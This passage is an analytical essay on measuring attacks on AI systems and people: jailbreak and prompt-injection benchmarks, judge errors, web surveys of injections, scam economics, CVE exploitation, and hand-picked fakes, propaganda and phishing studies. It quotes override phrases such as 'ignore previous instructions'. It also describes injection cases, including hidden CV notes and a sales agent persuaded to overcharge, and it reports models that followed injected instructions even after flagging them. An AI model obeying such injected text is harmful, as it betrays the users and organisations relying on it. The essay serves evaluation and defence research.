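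Repetition alone can therefore look like a sophisticated attack. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreak methods on Llama 2 7B with about 50 tries each. The best method succeeded on 88% of requests, and most stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues came close to the best result, with 83%, by repeating the plain requests. The comparison is rough, but nobody should credit a new jailbreak's technique unless it beats simple repetition.

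Counting the best of many tries is reasonable when real attackers can easily retry, but the resulting success rate can't be calculated from the one-try rate alone. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark got past Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case had the same 4.7% chance on each attempt, the chance of at least one success would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. That prediction is close for ten attempts but far too high for 100. Evidently, attackers had almost no chance in some cases, and more attempts did little to help.

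Prompt injection attacks on Opus 4.5 have published success rates of 0.5%, 2.5%, 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%, all from tests by the same company.

Attacks succeed much less often against more recent models. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Claude models had come close to a perfect score on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, and that a newer one with 1,130 widely applicable attacks in 28 scenarios has replaced it. On the new benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives 15-attempt rates of 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5, two other Anthropic models. Anthropic says that a later model, Mythos 5.1, is its most robust on this test.

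Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can be fairly compared, because both faced the same attacks under the same counting rule. It is less clear how much of Opus 5's improvement would carry over to new attacks. Dziemian says that AI companies receive the Arena's attacks on their own models and on open-weight models so that they can train defences, while the organisers hold some attacks back. A falling score can therefore reflect training on this family of attacks as well as better defences in general, and a fixed list of attacks cannot adapt as an attacker would.

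### When the judge is wrong

All these rates also depend on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of its mistakes:

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate. TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly labels as successes.

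The formula explains why the two equally vulnerable systems in the earlier example have different measured rates. For the first system, the judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, which gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60%. For the second, the figures are 76% and 16%, which gives 46%. The judge's overall accuracy is the same for both systems, so reporting it would not reveal the problem.

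False positives do the most damage when real successes are rare, as they are in competitions. Suppose that 3% of 10,000 attempts really succeed, and that the judge passes 90% of these and 1% of the failures. It will pass 270 real successes and 97 false ones. If a team keeps everything the judge passed, 26% of the attacks in its set will never have worked, even though the judge made few mistakes overall. This is a good reason to run a second, stricter judge over the attempts that passed before building a benchmark.

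Contestants also have an incentive to find the judge's mistakes, because they win prizes for attacks that pass. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives examples from the 2025 competition. One task was to make an agent answer in French against its instructions, and a contestant had it repeat a French word that closely resembles an English one. Another was to make a sales agent knowingly overcharge for insulin. A contestant persuaded the agent that the higher price was legal, so it did not knowingly do anything wrong. Automated attacks can exploit judges too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes one that uses a judge's scores to guide its search, which may lead it to text that fools the judge instead of text that gets a harmful answer.

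In the 2025 competition, contestants whose attacks were judged failures could appeal to a stronger AI model and then to a person. Nobody had a reason to appeal against a success, so appeals could only correct attacks wrongly judged as failures. The benchmark's judge was biased the other way, with instructions to be extremely strict and to give a lower score when unsure. Part of any difference between the competition rates and the benchmark rates may therefore come from the change of judge. The benchmark's grading also contained errors, which Anthropic and Gray Swan later found and corrected while testing Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Gray Swan*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety tests.

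The chance that a judge's error will be counted as a success also grows with the number of tries, as the Best-of-N attack showed. If a model never gives a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies at random, 392 tries will produce at least one false "success" about 98% of the time. A real judge's mistakes tend to cluster on certain requests, so the effect would usually be smaller, but a best-of-392 rate means little unless someone has checked the replies counted as successes by hand.

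The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) ran GCG on two older Meta models and gave the same 1,040 replies to eight automated judges. Wan also labelled every reply by hand.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

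The two models are about equally vulnerable according to the human labels. The HarmBench classifier makes Llama 3 look safer, mainly because it missed 14 replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI's moderation tool makes Llama 3 look more dangerous, largely because it flagged 32 refusals, most of them to requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool is given only the reply, and a refusal that mentions a bomb can look alarming without the request.

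The human labels are only a reference point, because they came from one person applying one definition of harm and include just 48 successes. The difference between the models under the HarmBench classifier is not statistically significant after Wan and colleagues correct for multiple comparisons. Still, changing the pass mark alone can change the success rate. For one judge that rated replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only scores of 5 did.

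Few papers give readers enough information to spot such problems. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 did not define harm and only five had developed their own definition. Most of the others used a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge.

Judge error is much less likely to overturn a large difference. Wan and colleagues also tested a method that changes a model's internal workings to disable its refusals. With each of the eight judges, this method scored 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG on both models.

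## What do real attackers deploy?

The contestants in Gray Swan's competitions were better informed than most real attackers, so an evaluator who wants to estimate average risk needs to know what attackers use outside competitions. The public web is the easiest place to look, because anyone can put a prompt injection on a web page and anyone can search for it.

### 15,387 injections on the public web

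In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions" and "forget past commands". The addresses came from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines, and got another 3,346 matches.

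Many of the matches were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches, often in groups of near-identical cases, and confirmed 15,387 of 31,206 as real instructions to an AI system. Only the Common Crawl figures indicate how often injections occur, because the team found pages through the other two services by searching for the phrases. In Common Crawl, the reviewers confirmed injections on 9,676 pages (about eight per million) and 285 hosts (about one in 87,000).

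Most of the injections are copies. Khodayari and colleagues grouped them into 363 templates, 54 of which cover 95% of cases. The most common template, a command for the AI to ignore its instructions and return random numbers, accounts for 23% of cases.

The team also worked out what each injection was for. Some have more than one purpose, so the counts add up to more than 15,387.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
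|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce garbage | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions for an unclear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, and data protection and bot detection as defensive. But the dataset has only 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 of them must appear in both of the first two rows. Site owners therefore probably wrote many of the disruptive prompts to punish companies that copy their content. In Common Crawl, site operators had placed 81% of the injections on their own sites. To a scraping company, such an owner is an adversary, but a very different kind from a thief.

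Even the number of hosts may exaggerate how many people are involved. One template, an instruction for the AI to repeat a fixed message indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, and 1,017 hosts send a custom header (technical information that a server sends before the page) called X-LLM. The close match suggests that a single operator or piece of software put the same injection on half of the hosts in the dataset.

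The attack in the CV example occurs in practice. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 injections promoting a job candidate, on 23 hosts. They also found job application pages where employers had hidden instructions to catch applicants who let an AI agent fill in the form.

### How often these injections work

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 distinct injected prompts, drawn at random, by asking 13 models to summarise a web page containing each one. They gave every model each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials, and read each reply to see whether the model had followed the injected instruction. The models did so in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

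| Format of the page | Model followed the injection | Trial ended in an error | Followed it, excluding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw server response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Small models reading plain text followed injections most often, in 8% of trials, or about 24 of 300. The other groups followed 2.4% to 3.4% of the injections in plain text and almost none in the other formats. The large models did slightly worse overall than the medium-sized ones.

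Khodayari and colleagues think plain text is riskier because it removes the clues that an instruction was hidden. A model reading HTML can see that a sentence is in white text on a white background, whereas in plain text it looks like any other sentence. They also warn that the rates for HTML and raw responses are low partly because some pages were too long for some models to process. Judging by the last column, this seems to explain little of the difference, although the pages that caused errors may not have been typical.

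The plain-text figure may be too low. More than half of the 15,387 injections are in headers, and converting a page to plain text normally discards them. If the sample included header injections, the models never saw the instruction in some of the plain-text trials.

These percentages don't measure average risk. Khodayari and colleagues removed duplicates before sampling, so a prompt that appeared on 1,000 pages had the same chance of selection as one on a single page. That makes sense for studying how models respond to different wordings, but estimating average risk would require weighting each injection by how often AI systems read it, which depends on how much AI traffic each page gets. Injections were rarer on the most popular sites, which suggests that an AI agent would encounter them less often than a simple count of pages implies.

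The test also leaves out most of what an agent does, because the models had no tools. A model that prints random numbers instead of a summary has failed, but the failure causes no financial loss. The results don't show whether an agent would have gone on to send an email or delete a file. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway, for example by warning the user about the page and then switching to German as instructed.

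The 1.6% is about half of the 3.2% of attempts that succeeded in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, even though the Arena defined success more strictly. The models, tasks and attackers all differed, so the comparison is very loose. But a line copied from a website would probably work less well than an attack that a contestant had revised for hours while watching the agent's responses.

### Pranks, search tricks and experiments

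In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, its own search of Common Crawl. Google's researchers looked for well-known phrases, used the Gemini model to judge whether each one was out of place on its page, and then had people review the results.

Most of the prompts they found were unsophisticated. Some site owners hid instructions telling AI assistants to change their tone as a joke, while others asked for summaries of their pages to include extra context. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors, and at least one of these prompts seemed to come from automated marketing software. One site tried to lure AI agents to a page that never finishes loading.

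Google also found a few attempts to steal data and some commands to delete all the files on a user's computer. It considered the deletion command it examined unlikely to succeed, and its example of data theft came from a site owner running an experiment. Security researchers had published more advanced methods of stealing data in 2025, but Google found no significant use of them.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. Google published only the percentage, so the increase could be hundreds of cases or a handful. If the category rose from 25 cases to 33, for example, one person with a few websites could have caused the whole increase. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to cut their costs.

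Both studies found that most injections are crude, but their results are not independent. The two teams searched the same archive for similar phrases, so they would have missed many of the same attacks.

### What these surveys miss

Unlike benchmarks, which are built from attacks that worked, surveys of real attacks are skewed toward the ones that are easy to find. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound.

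The first problem is that both teams relied on keyword searches. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections try to replace the model's current task directly, but many of their search phrases were variations on "ignore previous instructions", which is how somebody would do that. The fake HR note in the CV example says only that the candidate has already passed screening. It contains no suspicious phrase, so neither team would have found it. They would also have missed instructions in other languages or inside images.

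Suppose a research team searches for the 1,000 doctored CVs from the earlier example, of which 900 are crude and 100 polished. The team's keywords find 80% of the crude attacks but only 5% of the polished ones, so the team collects 725 attacks, of which five are polished. The table compares the success rates the team would expect with those from the curated set, where reviewers preferred polished attacks.

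| System | Found by keyword search | True rate, all 1,000 attacks | Curated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1% | 2.9% | 13.2% |
| B | 5.0% | 5.3% | 6.9% |
| C | 9.9% | 9.2% | 4.9% |

The true rate lies between the other two for every system, because the keyword search finds too few polished attacks and the curated set has too many. In this example the search comes closer to the true rate, since polished attacks are rare. But it represents successful attacks poorly. Of the 29 attacks that succeed against system A, 20 are polished, and the team would expect the search to find only one of those 20.

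Second, many attacks never appear on a public page. Applicants send their CVs by email or upload them to a form, so we can learn almost nothing from the 48 job-related injections about how many doctored CVs employers receive. Common Crawl also skips sites that require a login or refuse crawlers, which excludes most social media. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) describes attackers who put instructions in the data or tools that Google's AI uses to answer a request. Only the companies involved can survey those channels.

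Attackers can also hide from a survey on purpose. A website can send one version of a page to a particular AI agent and a clean version to everyone else, including Common Crawl. Khodayari and colleagues mention a report by Palo Alto Networks, a security company, that describes disguised injections and others that change dynamically. Attackers with something worth hiding are presumably the most likely to take such precautions.

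Common Crawl records a page as it was on the day of a visit, so it is much less likely to catch a short scam than a long-running one. An injection that stays online for a year is 52 times as likely to be there on a given day as one that stays for a week. Of the infected pages with a copy in the Internet Archive from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection then. A survey of this kind would find mostly long-lived injections in any case, so that figure may not mean that most injections are long-lived.

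AI companies can detect attacks that web surveys miss, but only on their own systems. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* discusses data from 832 accounts that had misused Anthropic's models. About two-thirds had used them to write malware. The firm points out that more skilled attackers may avoid Anthropic's monitoring by using other companies' models or open ones, so the people behind the 832 accounts could be less sophisticated than attackers in general.

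Lists of famous incidents include cases with no real attacker. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks on machine-learning systems, mostly from a public list kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. Some came from academics who broke into a real product without malicious intent. Others would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. Someone who built a "realistic" test set from the list would partly be testing against researchers' attacks.

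### Why a crude attack can be the sensible choice

These biases make it hard to say what proportion of attacks are crude, but there are good reasons to expect many of them. The simplest is that crude attacks take little time to make. Suppose an applicant can paste the line "approve this candidate" into a CV in one minute, and it works 1% of the time. That gives an average of one success per 100 minutes of work. Suppose a polished note takes ten hours to write and test, also takes one minute to paste, and works 20% of the time. The polished note yields more successes per hour only if the applicant sends it to about 32 or more employers.

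Sharing changes this calculation, because once somebody publishes a polished note that works, the next applicant can copy it in a minute. People already seem to copy from each other, since a few templates account for most web injections, but what they copy is mostly crude. That could change quickly if a much better template became popular.

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, gives a less obvious reason. In the scam he discusses, an email promises a share of a fortune, and the victim then has to send money to release it. On one website that collects these emails, 51% of them mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. "Nigerian scam" was already a well-known phrase, so a scammer who wanted as many replies as possible would have named almost any other country.

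Herley argues that scammers don't want as many replies as possible. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but every person who replies takes hours of correspondence, and most of them eventually realise what is going on. An absurd email puts off the people who would have realised later. The scammer's expected return is:

(d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C) × N

N is the number of people who receive the email, and d is the share of them who would end up paying, whom Herley calls viable. G is the net gain from a person who pays, and C is the cost of corresponding with one who doesn't. The other two terms depend on the email's wording: tp is the share of viable people who reply, and fp is the share of everyone else who replies.

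Suppose a scammer emails a million people, of whom 100 are viable. Each victim brings in $2,000, and each wasted correspondence costs $20. A plausible email draws replies from 80 of the viable people and 1% of the others, while an implausible one draws replies from 40 and 0.05%.

| Email | Viable people who reply | Others who reply | Gain from victims | Wasted effort | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
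| Plausible | 80 | 10,000 | $160,000 | $200,000 | −$40,000 |
| Implausible | 40 | 500 | $80,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 |

The implausible email finds half as many victims as the plausible one but makes a profit instead of a loss. Under Herley's break-even rule, answering everyone who replies is profitable only if the viable share of repliers exceeds C / (G + C), where G is the net gain from a viable replier and C is the cost of answering one who isn't viable. That threshold is 0.99% here, and the viable share is 0.8% for the plausible email and 7.4% for the implausible one.

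An evaluator who kept only the convincing scam emails for a test set would therefore discard the type that made money. A spam filter's results on that set would not show how it handles the emails people actually receive.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. The absurd emails could come from beginners who can't write anything better and rarely make money, while a few skilled scammers earn far more with other stories. This gap is serious because Herley infers what was profitable from a collection of emails that shows only what scammers sent.

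The two explanations lead to different predictions about AI. If scammers write absurd emails because they lack skill, access to a good language model should make the emails more convincing straight away. If they do it to screen people out, a better writing tool gives them a reason to change only if it also handles the correspondence. In the example above, suppose AI cuts the cost of a wasted correspondence from $20 to $1. The plausible email then makes $150,000 and the implausible one $79,500. The plausible email becomes the better choice once the cost falls below about $8.40. More generally, Herley argues that an attacker whose failures cost nothing has little reason for restraint.

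The screening argument doesn't carry over well to prompt injection. Someone who hides a line in a web page doesn't have to correspond with the systems that read it, so they lose nothing if thousands of systems ignore it. Crude injections make sense because they take little effort and one page can reach many systems, but they have no advantage over a better injection that takes the same effort.

### Attackers exploit few known software flaws

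Herley's model also predicts that attackers will leave alone many viable people, meaning those they could attack profitably. Suppose a scammer gains nine times as much from a successful attack as a failed one costs and, given one viable and one non-viable person, can pick out the viable one 90% of the time. If one person in ten is viable, the most profitable strategy reaches 82% of viable people. If only one in 100 is viable, it reaches 34%. The number of successful attacks therefore falls by a factor of 24 when viable people become ten times rarer.

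Organisations have kept public records of known software flaws for decades, which offers a way to check whether real attackers leave so many opportunities unused. Each flaw gets a CVE number, and according to *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, 2026), attackers have exploited about 5–7% of them. The number of new CVEs published each year rose from about 29,000 in 2023 to more than 40,000 in 2024.

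Security teams can't fix everything at once, so many start with the most severe flaws. The usual severity score, CVSS, rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how much damage it could do and how easily. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Version 5 came out in June 2026, and Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a 23% improvement over the previous version.

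More than 318,000 CVEs have been published, according to a press release for the new version reproduced in KBEW 98 Country's *Latest version of the industry’s leading exploitation prediction model*. Fixing every flaw with a severity score of 7 or more can mean fixing over half of them. If attackers have exploited at most 7% of all flaws, then at most about 14% of the flaws fixed this way are known to have been exploited.

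Empirical Security also publishes figures for stricter cut-offs. The last column is the share of exploited flaws covered divided by the share of all flaws fixed, so a team choosing flaws at random would score 1.

| Flaws fixed first | Share of all flaws | Share of exploited flaws covered | Improvement over random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 9.9 and above | 2.3% | 9.5% | 4 times |
| Severity 9.8 and above | 10% | 30% | 3 times |
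| Highest scores in the company's own prediction model | 7% | 90% | 13 times |

The 90% needs some caution because the company sells the model in the last row. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* supports the same conclusion, although it analysed an older version of EPSS and isn't fully independent evidence about the new one. It found that EPSS covered 93% of the risk for a given amount of work, while prioritising flaws with a severity of 9 or more covered 37%.

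Choosing flaws by severity is a lot like choosing attacks because they look impressive. It helps somewhat, since severe flaws are three or four times as likely as others to be exploited. But a test set made of flaws rated 9.8 and above would leave out 70% of the flaws that attackers used in the following month.

Cyentia also found that 38% of exploitation attempts targeted flaws published more than ten years earlier, and that fewer than 5% of exploited flaws affected more than one organisation in ten. For half of the flaws that attackers eventually exploited, the first attack came more than about four and a half months after publication, so a survey soon after a flaw is published would miss a lot of later use. The same delay could explain why Google found so little sign of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

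People are now finding flaws much faster, partly with AI, but attacks on those flaws have not risen to match. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), an article from the organisation that manages internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, discusses a report in which disclosures rose sharply while the number of flaws with confirmed or likely exploitation stayed largely flat. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that British officials were still saying much the same in early November 2026.

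These figures also come from a field survey, in which researchers count a flaw as exploited only when somebody notices the attack. If a spy agency quietly uses a flaw against three targets, that use may never appear in the data. Undetected attacks probably don't explain most of the gap between 5–7% and 100%, because the gap is so large, but they could still matter a great deal to the people targeted.

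### Old methods, used more often

Research on attacks has often focused on methods that real attackers don't seem to use. Many academic attacks, including GCG, find an input that makes the model fail by following gradients, which are calculations of how each small change to an input would affect the model's output. This normally requires a copy of the model or of a similar one.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, a team from industry and academia, titled their 2022 paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. They could not identify any attacker who had used gradients to craft a real attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

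*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this to systems that watch a company's network for intruders. An outsider can't see the gradients of such a system and can't easily send it test inputs. The features it monitors also depend on each other, so an attacker can't change one freely. The practical alternative is to make simple changes to the traffic without any knowledge of the model and hope that some get through.

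The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it may sound, since an intruder who has fooled a detection system is unlikely to publish the method. It is more convincing when combined with the effort involved, because someone who can get in with a stolen password has no reason to spend a week on optimisation. However, open-weight models may make gradients more useful than they were in 2022, because anyone can download one and look for attacks that transfer to other models.

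AI is changing the economics of hacking faster than it is changing hacking methods. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about this in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a marked rise since September in attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs, originally designed for red-teaming, use AI agents to look for weaknesses and exploit them. One called Artex was reportedly used to attack the European Commission.

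According to the agency, none of the weaknesses involved were new, and the tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. But the agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. They can find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agency added that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. In its annual review, NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it also expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing what they want.

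When attempts become cheaper, attackers can make more of them. This can greatly increase risk even if no individual attempt gets any better, because small chances add up over many tries. An evaluator who measured only the success rate per attempt would miss the increase. The added risk falls only on companies that have a weakness for an exhaustive search to find.

The agency's account probably has a selection effect as well. It describes the new frameworks as noisy, meaning easy to detect, and warns that future ones may be stealthier. Attackers who already work quietly would be less likely to appear in reported incidents. The agency has also become more concerned about frontier models. Its December follow-up, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warns that progress in these models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

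## Are hand-picked fakes harder to detect than typical ones?

Researchers can isolate the effect of hand-picking by showing some people a random sample of one AI system's output and others the best of it, then comparing how often each group spots the fakes. These fakes are adversarial examples aimed at people, and they succeed when someone mistakes them for a person's poem or a real photograph. Surveys of real attacks can't isolate the effect of hand-picking, because attackers don't publish the attempts they threw away.

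### Poems picked at random and poems picked by people

The most direct experiment, and one of the oldest, is Köbis and Mossink's *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (2020). They gave GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, the first two lines of poems by professional poets, including Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and had it write several poems from each opening. For one group of judges, the two researchers agreed on the best poem for each opening, and for the other group they drew one at random from the same outputs.

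Each of the 185 judges saw ten pairs of poems and had to say which poem in each pair came from a person. A correct answer could earn them €0.50. Guessing would give five correct answers on average. Judges who saw random GPT-2 poems averaged 6.55 correct answers, and judges who saw hand-picked ones averaged 5.37.

Judges mistook a random GPT-2 poem for a human one 34.5% of the time and a hand-picked one 46.3% of the time, so picking removed about three-quarters of their advantage over guessing. The gap of 11.8 percentage points is a direct measurement of the bias in the covariance formula.

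Köbis and Mossink conclude that people can't reliably identify the picked poems, a slightly stronger claim than their data support. The 95% confidence interval for that group runs from about 5.0 to 5.8 correct answers, so the judges may have had a slight ability that the experiment was too small to confirm. The statistical evidence for a difference between the two groups is much stronger, but that difference depends on ten openings and two people's taste, and a different pair of pickers might have done better or worse.

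### Unpicked poems from a later model

In 2024, Porter and Machery ran a similar test without hand-picking the poems. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of ten famous poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and used the first five it wrote for each. Readers saw these alongside five real poems by the same poet. They classified 46.6% of the poems correctly, slightly worse than guessing, and a second group of readers tended to prefer ChatGPT's poems to the real ones.

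The experiment had no hand-picked poems for comparison, so it can't show that a better model made picking unnecessary. Picking the most human-sounding poems could have pushed readers' accuracy even further below 50%.

In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) disputes the claim that the poems were indistinguishable from human ones. Davis found them trite and nearly identical in form. One simple rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. It correctly classifies about 88% of ChatGPT's poems and about 88% of the human poets' poems. Davis thinks that the readers had a mistaken idea of what AI poetry looks like, and that they would have scored very high if they had first seen five examples of each kind.

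Davis wrote the rule after reading the poems, so the 88% is probably a little too high. The rule also got 85% right on 702 poems in an anthology, but those were all by people, so this only shows that it usually labels human poems correctly. The objection is still a good one, because a one-sentence rule worked well on the same 50 poems that casual readers found very hard to classify.

Whether picking makes fakes harder to detect therefore depends on who is detecting them and what the picker knows. Excluding one "poem" that was just the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*, six of ChatGPT's 49 poems escape Davis's rule. Someone who knew the rule could publish only those six, reducing the rule's detection rate from 88% to zero. But someone who picked the poems casual readers liked best might keep none of the six.

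### Picked and unpicked images

The best evidence on hand-picking comes from photographs. For *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues used the image generators Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion to make more than 3,000 pictures of people. They kept 450, about one in seven, that didn't look obviously fake at first glance. Visitors to a public website then tried to tell these from real photographs.

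To measure the effect of their own selection, Kamali and colleagues took 39 of the 450 images and ran each prompt again at least 11 times. They kept all 482 new images, regardless of quality. Of these, 408 were easier to spot as fake than the original from the same prompt. The original was harder to spot than the average new image for 35 of the 39 prompts, but harder to spot than every new image for only 18. A forger could therefore do about as well as the research team by making a dozen images and posting the most convincing one, provided the forger could tell which one that was.

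Hand-picking images lowered viewers' accuracy by an average of 7.8 percentage points for Midjourney, 16.9 for Stable Diffusion and 19.0 for Firefly. By comparison, giving viewers one second instead of unlimited time lowered their accuracy on AI-generated images by about ten points. For one Stable Diffusion prompt, 37% of viewers recognised the hand-picked image as a fake, compared with a median of 59% for the 12 unpicked images from the same prompt (range 42% to 83%).

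The advantage of the picked images was very uneven:

| Viewers who spotted the picked image | Average advantage over unpicked images |
|---|---|
| 30–50% | 31 points |
| 50–60% | 23 points |
| 60–70% | 11 points |
| 70–80% | 8 points |
| Over 80% | 4 points |

Part of this pattern is regression to the mean, since the top row contains the images that turned out exceptionally well. The same team also picked the images in the bottom row by eye, so a forger who picks this way can't count on a gain of 31 points.

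Kamali and colleagues report that people correctly identified 76% of AI-generated images, but they calculated this after removing 68 fakes that more than 90% of viewers had spotted. Including those would raise the figure to about 79%. The rate would be higher still for the generators' typical output, because the study used hand-picked images.

Picking helps more when a model's outputs vary more in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of three outputs will on average be 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 12 about 1.6. Picking could therefore matter less as models become more consistent, but not just because their average quality rises. Midjourney's smaller gain may reflect greater consistency, but it may also reflect the prompts, since three-quarters of the Stable Diffusion images in the main experiment were portraits, compared with 30% for the other two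 generators. All these images date from 2024 or earlier, so the gain could be quite different for current generators.

### Propaganda

A fake article that changes what readers believe doesn't have to pass as human work. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles from covert campaigns that probably had Iranian or Russian state backing, and had GPT-3, a 2020 model, write three articles on each one's topic. They surveyed 8,221 Americans about the main claim of each original article, such as the claim that most US drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians.

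| What respondents had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all of them | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from edited prompts, all of them | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles from edited prompts, best of three | 52.7% |

Reading an unpicked GPT-3 article raised agreement with its claim by 19 points, and discarding bad articles added another two. To get those two points, one person read 18 short articles and removed two that never made the intended claim. The averages imply that the rejected articles did about 19 points worse than the others on the same topics, so they probably persuaded almost nobody. This kind of picking takes little effort and removes failed articles, but most of the output didn't need it.

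The 52.7% figure is probably too high. Goldstein and colleagues used the same survey answers to pick the best article on each topic and to measure its effect, so some of the articles will have been picked partly by luck. If respondents were spread evenly over the articles, each article had about 390 readers. With samples of that size, choosing the best of three would add about two percentage points even if all three were equally persuasive. A real propagandist would also have to guess which article was best or pay for a survey to find out.

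### Phishing

A phishing email is meant to trick its recipient into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. In *spear* phishing, the attacker tailors the message to the recipient. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that searches the web for information about a person and then writes them an email. They sent one email to each of 101 volunteers, most of them from universities, who had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails".

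In one experiment, a generic scam email got 12% of its recipients to click, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that a person had checked and sometimes edited. Each group had about 25 people, so the last two figures each represent roughly 14 clicks. The experiment showed no sign that checking helped, but it was far too small to rule out a useful benefit.

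Checking an email took an average of one minute when it needed no changes, and 2 minutes 41 seconds when a person edited both the research and the text. Doing everything by hand took about 34 minutes per target. At one minute each, checking 1,000 emails would take nearly 17 hours, and the tool could write them for about $40.

Checking also seems to have become less necessary. Heiding and colleagues judged that 71% of their AI-written emails needed no changes, compared with 25% in a study the year before, though the older percentages are all multiples of 25, which suggests that they come from only a handful of emails. Click rates also suggest that checking is less necessary now. In the earlier experiment, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), GPT-4's emails got click rates of up to 44%, while emails that people wrote using a set of psychological rules got up to 79%.

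A much larger experiment found that phishing emails tailored by people still worked much better than automated ones. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. The click rate was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for automatically personalised ones, and 24.2% for those a person had tailored to each recipient.

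The two studies conflict less than they seem to because their methods differed. Heiding and colleagues used a leading commercial model and knew each volunteer's field of work. Their human experts wrote a single email for the whole group. Czybik and colleagues started with only an email address, read five search results per person and used open models run on local machines. Their human writers tailored every message. The larger study is the better guide to ordinary click rates because its recipients hadn't signed up to receive emails from strangers.
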